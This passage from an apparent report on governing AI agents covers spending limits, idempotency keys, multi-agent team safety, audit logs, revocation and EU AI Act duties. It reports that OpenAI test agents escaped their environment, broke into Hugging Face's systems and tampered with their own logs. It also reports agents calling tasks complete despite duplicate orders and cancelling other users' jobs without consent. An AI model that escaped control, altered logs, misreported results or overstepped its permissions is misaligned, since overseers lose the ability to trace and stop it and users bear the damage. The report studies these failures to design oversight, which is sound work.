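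Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight falls almost entirely on users, who mostly lack the means to do it. A user may have to follow a long stream of actions, spot the wrong one and foresee its effects while trying to get their own work done. Long reliance on automation also weakens the skills this requires. On this view, clicking "approve" mainly creates a record that somebody agreed, which a provider can point to when things go wrong (whether the law accepts that is a separate matter).

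Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, agree that current approvals work badly but think people are indispensable. They argue that instructions leave out some facts about what a user wants, which no model can supply, however capable, and that a model that screens actions can fall for the same attacks as the agent. They also found that 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source systems they studied in April 2026 asked for approval during a task, and that none relied on a model alone. That last argument is weaker now that Anthropic has made automatic screening its default, though auto mode still falls back on the user.

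The argument about missing facts holds up better, and the 132 actions that broke unstated rules support it. But it justifies asking only about things the user knows. Someone buying a printer can judge whether $318 is too much, but probably not whether a shell command will delete the wrong folder, so their approval of the command protects nobody. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they are evidently willing to say no when they understand the question. It therefore makes sense to ask people about goals, money and recipients, and to leave technical effects to enforced limits and screening models.

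A provider that relies on approval should also measure whether it works, for example by planting harmless test requests and publishing how many users catch them. Users' impressions are a poor measure, since Yan's participants reported feeling highly in control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the fewest unrequested actions.

Even a well-informed approval comes only from the user, who isn't always the person affected. If the agent is about to send Alice a colleague's home address, the user can approve the message, but the colleague hasn't agreed to share the address. Before sharing information like that, the agent should ask the person it concerns, or else leave it out.

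## What happens to limits when several agents act together?

If a shopping agent permits two helpers to buy one printer each for up to $300, one may buy from Shop A and the other from Shop B. Both helpers obey their grants, but the user can end up paying up to $600 for two printers. In general, n agents with a limit of b each can spend up to n × b in total. Attenuation doesn't prevent this, because it limits each grant separately.

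A limit on the agents' total spending needs a shared record of how much is left. Someone who sees every purchase has to keep that record, such as the agent provider or the company that holds the user's card details.

### Why checking the balance isn't enough

A shared record still fails if agents check it first and update it later. The first helper reads that $300 is left. The second helper reads the same figure before the first has paid, and both go ahead.

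The remedy is an *atomic reservation*, which checks the balance and sets the money aside in one indivisible step. Let L be the limit, S the money already spent and R the money reserved for purchases in progress. A request to spend up to m succeeds only if

S + R + m ≤ L

and the same step adds m to R. With a limit of $300, the first helper's request succeeds because 0 + 0 + 300 ≤ 300. The second fails because 0 + 300 + 300 = 600. If the printer then costs $280, the record moves $280 from R to S and releases the other $20.

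Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested this with three agents sharing a budget of 60 units for calls to an AI model. Each call cost 23 units, but the agents had to allow 31 because they couldn't know the cost in advance. When they checked the budget and recorded their spending afterwards, they spent 69 units in all 30 runs. With atomic reservations, they never overspent. (The model ran at its most predictable setting, so this is more like one demonstration repeated 30 times than 30 independent tests.)

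With reservations, only one of the three agents could proceed. Two reservations would have taken 62 units, over the budget of 60, although two calls would have used only 46. Dividing the budget equally in advance was worse, because each agent got 20 units, too few to reserve a call.

Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets. The worst overrun cost one user about $2,150. The reports can't show how common overruns are, because Khan searched for them. Khan recommends a shared quota service for agents running on many machines, since a lock inside one program can't control the others.

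### An order that gets no reply

Suppose a helper reserves $300 and sends its order, but the shop doesn't reply. The order may have failed, it may have succeeded without the confirmation getting through, or it may still be on its way. If the helper tries again, the user may get two printers.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on simulated services such as billing and email. When a request had succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked whether it had gone through before retrying, and only 0.5% of runs produced a duplicate. When the request was still on its way, checking found nothing, and 56% of runs produced a duplicate. Even GPT-6 Astra, the best model in the test, duplicated 25% of these late requests.

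Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. Until a delayed order arrives, an agent can't tell it from one that has vanished. An agent that would eventually reorder after an order vanishes will therefore also reorder when one is delayed for long enough. Waiting works only if somebody knows the longest possible delay. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour before trying again still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

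A better remedy is an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. If the shop receives the same key twice, it carries out the request once and returns the original result the second time. Offering keys for every operation cut Li's duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 late requests that agents repeated with the original key produced a duplicate. In two other cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, and both produced duplicates.

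Models can also choose the wrong key when they retry. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) showed GPT-5.6 Luna an extra, invalid key. The model reused the correct key in 39 of 40 tests when the prompt called the invalid one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Ordinary code should therefore store the correct key and attach it to every retry, so that the model never has to choose.

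Agents may not tell users about duplicates. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated something.

### When the agent changes its plan

Idempotency keys protect against repeating the same request, but an agent may respond to silence from Shop A by ordering a different printer from Shop B. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) gives a typical recipe for a key:

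key = hash(agent, type of action, contents, approximate time)

The key depends on the order's contents and the agent placing it, so choosing a different printer or using a second helper produces a new key. Shop B also has no record of the first key. Ordinary duplicate detection therefore treats the second order as new. The two orders share only the user's purpose, so the shared record has to cover the errand ("one printer, at most $300") as well as each request.

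*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, has a suitable rule for uncertain outcomes. It releases a reservation if the operation definitely never started. If the outcome stays unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the maximum. For the printer errand, a cautious version could work like this:

| Time | Event | What the shared record does |
|---|---|---|
| 14:10 | Helper 1 asks to buy a printer | Reserves $300 and the one permitted printer |
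| 14:11 | Helper 2 asks to buy a printer | Refuses, because nothing is left |
| 14:12 | Helper 1 orders from Shop A and gets no reply | Keeps the reservation |
| 14:15 | Helper 1 wants to order from Shop B instead | Refuses, because the first order may still go through |
| 14:30 | Shop A confirms that it has cancelled the order and won't accept it later | Releases the reservation |
| 14:31 | Helper 1 asks again | Reserves $300 and one printer for Shop B |

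If Shop A never answers, the user can't buy a printer. Letting the reservation expire would fix that but bring back the risk of buying two printers, so it seems best to ask the user whether to take the risk. Li's results give some support to this. The strongest models produced fewer duplicates on services with no way to check past requests (13%) than on services with one (28% to 31%). When they had no check, they usually asked a human operator, whereas when they had one, they trusted it even though it couldn't detect late requests.

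### Teams in which nobody checks the result

A shared record can enforce a limit on money or printers, but not a requirement such as "the finished system must be safe", which isn't a quantity that agents can reserve. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to such requirements when a team does the work, comparing single Claude agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

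In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases in the test group of 100 would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The safety score was the share of cases caught.

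In the other task, they built a news recommender that had to attract views while keeping misinformation out of its top 50 articles. These goals also conflicted, and the safety score was the share of recommendations that weren't misinformation. On both tasks, teams scored lower than single agents:

| Model | Sepsis: points lost by the team | News: points lost by the team |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
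| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the team on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Teams ran the finished program on real data less often, noticed fewer missed patients, and were less likely to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap. They accounted for only 16% of the news gap, which wasn't statistically significant, so something else must explain most of it. The 84% is weaker evidence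 than an experiment would provide, because the researchers observed these behaviours but didn't control them.

The researchers then changed how the teams worked. These are the average gains over an ordinary team, in percentage points:

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
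| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible didn't reliably help either. The safety lead was responsible for the whole system and could edit any file in it. In a third set of tasks, which involved writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of Opus 4.1 teams above those of a single agent.

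The safety lead's power to edit everything conflicts with least privilege, because anyone who hijacks that agent can change the whole project. A safer version might let the lead test everything and block a release, but leave the repairs to the programmers. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't try that version, and they tested only Claude models.

Tomašev and colleagues worry about a similar problem in chains of delegation, where each agent may pass on a harmful request because it breaks no fixed rule. They propose that agents challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person to verify them. This proposal is also untested, and it would add to the approval requests that people already skim.

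### When each user has a separate agent

The programmers in those teams at least shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, looked at agents that serve different users but draw on the same resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared a single agent serving everyone with separate agents that could message each other. The results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were:

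| Setting | What the percentage measures | Opus 5: one agent / separate agents | Sonnet 5: one agent / separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
| Programmers share test machines before a deadline | Value of accepted code, compared with the best possible | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
| Patients share a clinic's full calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% / 71% | 74% / 65% |
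| Friends or colleagues share an order or booking | Cases where the group respected one user's special request | 88% / 44% | 75% / 37% |

In the computing setting, many agents never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Other agents interfered with users' jobs. The system let any agent cancel anyone's jobs, and the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, but this did not help the users whose jobs were stopped.

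One of the shared orders was a $92 dinner for four colleagues. Darius, who has coeliac disease, wanted only two gluten-free side dishes, to leave more money for the others. Across all the scenarios in this setting, the agent that placed the order was almost always sent the special request, but received it in time in only 47% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. In the other cases, the agent checked out too early.

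### What a network operator can do

Whoever runs a shared system can set conditions for every agent in it, while a user controls only their own agent. Paliskara and colleagues reran group orders that had failed, this time blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages. The group respected the request in 73% of the Opus 5 cases and 62% of the Sonnet 5 cases, compared with 46% and 30% in reruns of the same cases without the block.

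Common rules also helped. At the clinic, agents were told to book urgent patients before ending the call and not to offer alternatives to a same-day visit. They succeeded in 95% of cases with Opus 5 and 92% with Sonnet 5, better than one agent serving everyone without those instructions. But in 73% of the Opus 5 runs with group orders, an agent still overrode someone's request after being told not to.

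Naming a coordinator had mixed results. In the computing setting, a team lead helped at every group size, though less reliably in the largest groups. In the hardest software scenario, adding a lead without guidance reduced Opus 5's score from 65% to 38%. With no lead, telling the Opus 5 agents which changes mattered most raised the score to 97%. A coordinator seems most useful when somebody has already settled the priorities. A company can set priorities for its staff, but shoppers competing for the last printer have no reason to accept a marketplace's ranking of their needs.

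An operator can sometimes help a group just by making its agents different. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment with groups of nine agents. Giving each agent a different number raised average completions from 6.00 to 7.25 with one model and from 5.04 to 7.25 with another. Giving all nine the same number didn't produce this improvement, and a third model didn't use the numbers. Only someone who can see the whole group can reliably give each agent a different number.

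All these results come from simulations in which the researchers controlled every agent. They deliberately made resources scarce and selected clinic scenarios that a single Sonnet 5 agent could handle well, which may exaggerate the advantage of using one agent. On an open network, agents come from rival companies, some will ignore published rules, and few users would share their health notes with a coordinator they didn't choose. Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces may have no lead or common guidance. Checks that the platform enforces, such as reservations, idempotency keys and the block on early checkout, should carry over best to open networks because they don't depend on the agents' cooperation.

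Quotas per principal, such as five printers per buyer, are still a proposal for open networks, and they work only if the operator can tell which agents act for the same principal. Equal quotas can also waste a scarce resource, as happened when each of Khan's agents received too little to make a single call. An operator could let principals pool or return unused shares, but someone would then have to watch for people selling them.

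Coordinated agents are harder to detect because each can stay below its own limit while the group does serious damage. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed that groups of agents can cause real harm. An operator could look for accounts that share a payment method, pass work to one another or act in sequence. Similar behaviour alone is weak evidence of coordination, because agents running on the same model often make the same choice without communicating. If a thousand Muse users ask for a cheap printer on the same morning, their agents may all go to the same product page, and a detector that treats this as an attack will lock out a thousand customers.

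## How are an agent's actions recorded, traced and stopped?

Showing that an agent overstepped, or that a group of accounts belongs together, requires usable records of the agents' actions. Many logs lack details that an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's agent that reads customer records and then emails someone outside the company. The log includes both actions, but not that a policy check blocked the first draft of the email, that the agent reworded it, and that a person approved the second version. An auditor therefore can't tell whether the agent did its job properly or found a way around the rule.

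### What a record has to contain

For the printer errand, a good record of the order would answer five questions:

| Question | What to record | In the printer errand |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | The agent, its provider and the model it ran on | The shopping agent, not its helper |
| For whom? | The principal, and any agents in between | The user |
| Under which grant? | The version in force at the time, and any approval | Version 1: one printer, at most $300, until 16:00 |
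| On what information? | What the agent read before it decided | Shop B's product page as it stood at 14:20 |
| With what effect? | The exact request and its result | One printer ordered for $280, with the shop's order number |

The information the agent relied on is the hardest part to record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends logging what each tool returned and linking it to later decisions, but warns that these links take more resources to store and search than any other part of a log. They are most useful after a prompt injection, when the order itself may look normal and the reason the agent chose that printer can be found only in the page it read.

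One missing field can make it impossible to tell whether an agent obeyed a rule. If the log records a purchase but omits the total, nobody can tell whether the agent stayed within its $300 limit, however many other events the log contains. Nian and colleagues call such cases undecidable and count them separately from cases where the agent obeyed or broke the rule.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers also record the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. This can help explain a strange purchase. But the reasoning is only the model's own account, so it is weaker evidence than the shop's record of the order.

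### Linking and protecting the logs

The agent provider, the shop and the email service keep separate logs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests giving every task and every step an identifier, and recording with each step the identifier of the step that caused it. If all three companies record that the order and the email belong to task W-81, an investigator can trace either one back to the user. Without the shared identifier, the investigator has to match times and amounts, which is unreliable when thousands of people use the same agent.

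Someone has to get the companies to use the same identifiers. The Singapore Consensus assigns this job to the operator of the software that coordinates the agents. That makes sense inside one company, but nobody coordinates a user's agent and three unrelated shops. A shared identifier would also let the shops combine what they know about the user, unless the agent provider used pairwise identifiers here too and kept the list that links them.

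*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes that the organisation receiving a request should keep its own signed log of every action it allowed. For example, a shop that accepts an order from an agent would still have its own record of the order if the agent provider lost or altered its records. ATI's log doesn't yet include who delegated to whom, so it would identify the agent that placed the order but not the chain of agents that delegated the task to it.

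A log can make tampering detectable by chaining its entries together. Let eₙ be the nth entry, and let H be a function that turns data into a short fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

If someone changes the second entry from $280 to $180, h₂ no longer matches, and neither does any later fingerprint. But a person who controls the whole log can recalculate all the fingerprints or drop the last few entries. To prevent this, the log's owner can sign the entries and regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider. A signature only proves who wrote an entry, and a dishonest company can still sign a false one, so it helps if the other side keeps its own log.

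*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system that records each action before allowing it, so no action can take place without a record. A second entry must follow with the result. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action beforehand and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is little compared with the time a model takes to respond. Only two of the existing approaches they surveyed offered any protection of this kind. The proposed AI AGENT Act would require agents to maintain auditable records in real time, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

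### Logs that reveal too much

A complete log of the printer errand contains the user's address, the email to Alice and perhaps a colleague's details from the mailbox. It may also contain working credentials, which makes it attractive to thieves. The colleague never used the agent and probably doesn't know the log exists.

ATI stores fingerprints of a request's contents instead of the contents. If the shop and the user later disagree about an order, either can produce the original text and show that it matches. But if both have deleted the text, it can't be recovered from the fingerprint. A plain fingerprint also gives little protection to contents that are easy to guess. Anyone could calculate the fingerprint of every price up to $300 and see which one matches, unless the system mixes in a secret value first.

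Privacy and accountability therefore conflict most over what the agent read. It seems reasonable to keep the identities, the grant and the amounts for as long as someone might dispute the order. The pages and messages could be encrypted separately and deleted much sooner, though investigators who start late would then miss some evidence. The log shouldn't contain credentials, because a reference number is enough to show which one the agent used.

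### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | They break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
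| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an autonomous AI system, with no known operator |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |

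Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions. It could reconstruct what they had done and which credentials they had taken, but it couldn't tell which model they ran on or who had started them, so it couldn't name a suspect when it reported the intrusion to the police. The commercial AI models it first used to analyse the log would not process so many attack commands, so it used an open model on its own computers instead.

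OpenAI could see its agents' actions and much of their written reasoning, but its staff hadn't connected any of this with Hugging Face. The failure had more to do with people not understanding the records than with missing records. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed agents getting forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff looking into another alert advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

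OpenAI (2026) found that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and said it would continue to notify the services' owners directly. Those owners probably saw even less of what happened, and the agents' activity may have looked to them like that of ordinary customers.

The two companies identified the agents by comparing what they had found. OpenAI discovered Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account that OpenAI had traced. Any one of these clues might have been a coincidence or a false trail, but together they were strong evidence. The comparison took less than a day but came nine days after the break-in began, because neither company had known whom to ask. An identity registry wouldn't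 have helped, since agents that aren't supposed to be online are unlikely to have registered.

An outside review counted roughly 700 OpenAI agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI confirmed the figure (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). The reviewers, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research, also found that the agents had put a lot of work into tampering with the logs of their own actions (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). This is a good reason to store logs where agents can't reach them.

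### What withdrawing a grant can stop

Once someone notices that an agent is misbehaving, the obvious response is *revocation*, which means withdrawing its grant or credentials. Zhou and Zhang point out that the effect depends on how far the agent has got:

| Stage | What revocation does | What else the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent hasn't acted yet | Blocks the action, if the service checks for revocation | Nothing |
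| The agent has read some data | Blocks further reading | Control over the copies it made |
| The agent has sent an order | Blocks another attempt | The shop's help to cancel the first |
| The email has reached Alice | Nothing | Alice's agreement to delete it |

Software may report that it has stopped an agent while some of the agent's work continues. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains the limits of the usual signals. A reply that accepts a cancellation doesn't prove that the work has ended, and both MCP and A2A treat cancellation as a request. If the agent's program exits, its helpers may still be running elsewhere. A revoked token no longer works, but a service may already have accepted an order made with it or issued a second token that still works.

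*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested pausing and stopping in six frameworks, the toolkits that developers use to build agents. Five of them could pause an action for approval, but in all five another action in the same step could go ahead during the pause. Some cancelled or timed-out runs also completed an action after the framework reported that they had ended. In tests with real models, an action went ahead during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This should be rarer in everyday use, because the models made changes one at a time on more realistic customer-service tasks.

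Khan's remedy is to route every action through a separate program that refuses actions from a stopped run. It blocked all the failures found in the six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each change. Zhu and Wang similarly found, in a small set of tests, that a late action still got through after a cancellation alone, but not when the service receiving it also blocked the old authority. Both solutions fail if the agent has another route to the service.

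### A withdrawn grant and a missing reply

Suppose the helper has permission to buy the printer. It orders from Shop A at 14:12 and gets no reply, and at 14:20 the user withdraws the permission. The helper can't try again, but Shop A may already have accepted the order, or may accept it a minute later.

As with any missing reply, the printer should stay reserved in the shared record. The agent provider should also record which version of the grant covered the order, and carry the reservation over if the user issues a new grant. Without that reservation, the new grant would start from zero, and the user might end up with two printers.

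Next, somebody has to ask Shop A what happened. This is awkward if the withdrawn grant was also what allowed the agent to look up orders. It would be better for the provider to keep a narrow permission to check and cancel existing orders, which can't buy anything. There are then three possible results:

- Shop A confirms that it has cancelled the order and won't process it later, so the provider can close the case.
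- Shop A accepted the order before 14:20. The agent had authority at the time, and the user now has to ask for a cancellation or return the printer.
- Shop A doesn't answer, or can't say when it accepted the order.

Zhu and Wang would call the third result *indeterminate*, and would not let a system record it as a success just because enough time has passed. The user still wouldn't know whether a printer is coming, but "we don't know yet" is more useful than a false "cancelled".

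If Shop A accepts the order at 14:21, after the withdrawal, its records should show whether it had received notice by then. Who bears the cost is a question of liability.

### Agents with more than one principal

Suppose a company's office manager and IT manager both use the same purchasing agent, which uses a helper run by another firm. If the IT manager withdraws permission, the purchasing agent should still be able to work for the office manager.

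Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, express this with a map of delegations, G. Let reach(G) be all the agents that get authority from some principal, directly or through other agents. If someone withdraws one delegation, e, the agents that should lose their authority are

reach(G) ∖ reach(G without e)

These are the agents in the first set but not in the second. Here, both agents still get authority from the office manager, so neither is cut off. A cruder system that stops everything below the withdrawn delegation would wrongly shut down both. If the IT manager were the only principal, both agents should be stopped, but a system that can only track agents inside the company would miss the helper.

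A subtler error can occur when both managers withdraw permission at once. If the system handles each request separately, it finds the other manager's permission still in place each time, so it stops nobody. It has to remove both delegations before working out who has lost authority.

In 500 test runs, VERA preserved all 320 shared agents that the cruder system would have stopped. The runs repeated 25 set-ups 20 times each, so they don't show how common sharing is. The rule also assumes that one manager's permission is enough. If the company requires permission from both managers, a single withdrawal should stop the agent.

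Unfinished work needs separate treatment. If the purchasing agent was halfway through ordering 20 laptops for the IT manager, it shouldn't complete the order just because the office manager still trusts the agent. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, the order could continue only if the office manager's grant independently covered it and the system explicitly moved the order to that grant.

### Who can stop an agent, and how fast?

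Five parties can usually stop at least part of what an agent does:

| Who | What they can stop | How soon | Whom a mistake could hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Their own agent's task | At once, where services check for revocation; otherwise when the token expires | Mostly the user |
| Agent provider | All the agents it runs | Seconds for one agent, possibly days for all copies | All its customers |
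| Platform | The agent's actions on its own site | At the next request | Others who use the same agent |
| Payment firm | New payments | At the next payment | The user's other purchases |
| Host, whose computers run the agent | The running program | Once it finds the right machine | Other programs on the same account |

Stopping an agent can require more than one organisation. Hugging Face could shut the intruding agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could shut them down where they were running. OpenAI stopped the active tests on 20 July and reported on 23 July that all work involving that family of models had ended. On 25 July it halted training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down another version of the model, which it had identified only after the earlier shutdown. A provider needs an up-to-date list of what is running because it can't shut down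 copies it has lost track of.

Stopping too much is also harmful, particularly when other agents have already used the faulty one's work. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a smart home where one agent produced a faulty schedule, an assistant read it and controlled a lamp, and an unrelated agent controlled two other devices. Blocking the schedule was enough when the alarm came before the assistant had read it. When the alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work, blocking the schedule still let through 13 faulty lamp commands. Blocking every device prevented those commands but also stopped all ten of the unrelated agent's commands.

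Airlock records which agents have read what, and stops only those that a fault has reached. In one case, it blocked the 13 faulty commands and allowed the other ten. Stopping the assistant's whole team worked equally well in this case, so Airlock's advantage depends on how the work is divided. Airlock can also be slow, as a stop command sometimes took more than two seconds to reach the busiest part of the system. It also assumes that agents don't try to evade it.

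When a delay does little harm, it seems best to pause an agent first and revoke its authority permanently only after someone has looked at the evidence. Otherwise, a competitor or a prankster could shut down a shop's agent with a false complaint. The user also needs a way to appeal. Under the AI AGENT Act, platforms could revoke an agent's access for security reasons but would have to report refusals to the FTC, which could review them. This would give wrongly blocked agents some protection, though a review that takes weeks would come too late for an urgent purchase. The FTC could also remove a provider from its register.

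### Incident reports and model deployment cards

After an incident, other networks need to know what to look for in their own logs, as Wikimedia's late discovery of OpenAI's agents showed. The most useful details to report would be those that helped OpenAI and Hugging Face (times, account names, server names and stolen credentials), but publishing them all could help other attackers. Notifying the affected companies quickly and privately, then publishing an account, would avoid most of that risk.

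California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that include incident reporting for the most powerful AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But California said the Hugging Face incident didn't meet the reporting threshold in its law, SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That threshold looks too high if hundreds of agents can enter another company's systems without meeting it. OpenAI itself later asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

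The proposed federal Secure AI Development Act would create a voluntary reporting system. OpenAI came forward within about a day of making the connection, but Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and was looking for those responsible. A company would have much less reason to volunteer if nobody had noticed the damage its agents caused.

Incident reports cover only individual failures. Hadfield and colleagues also describe a proposal for *model deployment cards*, regular reports on how a company's models behave after release. Existing model cards rely mainly on tests done before release, which can miss rare behaviour. A deployment card could cover customers' use of the models, including misuse, incidents reported to the police, and the models' honesty and reliability with users. It could also cover what happens inside the company, including agents' attempts to escape, cheating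 on tasks, collusion between agents, and how many employees can access the model's weights (the data that make up the trained model).

Companies might publish the cards every quarter and share some details only with auditors or regulators. Hadfield and colleagues think that one company could start voluntarily, because developers already have most of the data, and that this could put pressure on the others. No law requires the cards yet.

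The cards would help spot trends, such as a steady rise in escape attempts, but would be too slow to warn the next victim. They would also depend on what each company notices and chooses to count. OpenAI's agents got forbidden internet access in May 2026, but incident responders didn't grasp how serious this was until July. An honest card for April to June could therefore have left out the most important event of the quarter. A company that monitors its agents closely may also look worse than one that barely checks. The cards should therefore state how much of the agents' activity the company monitored, and an outside auditor should test whether that monitoring works.

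## What are developers, users and institutions each expected to do?

Most of what official bodies ask of companies that build or use AI agents is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act, the main exception, is binding. Singapore has published a voluntary framework for organisations that deploy agents, and six national cybersecurity agencies have published joint guidance with no legal force. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still largely asking questions.

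As of December 2026, the main duties are:

| Party | Duties | Source | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Document the model, summarise its training data, and manage the risks of the most powerful models | EU AI Act | Yes, in the EU |
| Agent provider | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, and mark the content it generates | EU AI Act | Yes, in the EU |
| Agent provider | Give each agent its own identity, build in logs, and let people interrupt it | Cybersecurity agencies | No |
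| Deploying organisation | Decide who is responsible, limit the agent's access, and require approval for serious actions | Singapore's framework and the cybersecurity agencies | No |
| Deploying organisation | Assign trained people to oversee high-risk uses, and keep the logs | EU AI Act | From December 2027 |
| Individual user | Follow the usage policy and report faults | Singapore's framework and the provider's terms | Only the terms, as a contract |
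| Platform | Admit users' agents, if the platform is large enough | The proposed AI AGENT Act | No |
| Public authority | Enforce the AI Act | EU AI Act | Yes, in the EU |

Private individuals have the fewest duties. The AI Act's rules for "deployers" don't cover anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional purpose. A company that uses an agent to buy a printer for its office is therefore a deployer, but someone who uses the same agent to buy one for their home isn't.

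Since 2023, China's binding rules on generative AI have made companies that offer it to the public responsible for the content it generates. But the rules date from before agents were widely available, and responsibility for content doesn't cover an agent's actions, such as making an unwanted purchase.

### What the EU AI Act already requires

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are broad enough to cover them. The Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether to treat it as posing a systemic risk. If the Commission does so, the developer has to manage those risks, including the risks of using the model in agents. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models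 since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

Since the same date, Article 50 has required providers to design agents that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission's guidelines also ask that the agent disclose whom it is acting for. If a provider isn't sure whether its agent will deal with people, the agent should say by default that it is an AI wherever such contact is reasonably likely. So if the printer agent writes to Alice itself, it should tell her that it is an AI and name the user.

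Article 50 protects people, so it does much less for websites. A shop whose checkout involves no staff may get no information under it, and it would mostly not resolve Amazon's complaint that Meta's agent Muse doesn't identify itself.

The duty to name the principal also has a weaker legal basis than the duty to disclose the AI. In July, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) stated that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, and the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) now describes them as adopted. But even adopted guidelines can only interpret the law, and Article 50 itself mentions only that the person is dealing with an AI, so a provider could argue in court that it needn't name anyone.

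Which authority enforces these rules depends partly on who made the underlying model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* says that the EU's AI Office covers systems whose provider also made the model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms. National authorities cover most others. OpenAI's own agent therefore falls to the AI Office, while a start-up's agent running on the same OpenAI model would usually fall to a national authority. The two authorities may well apply the same rule differently.

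### High-risk agents and the 2026 delay

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses, which include recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products.

A general-purpose agent can both buy a printer and rank job applicants, but only the second is a high-risk use. According to Mayer Brown, under draft guidance from May 2026, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't exclude high-risk uses.

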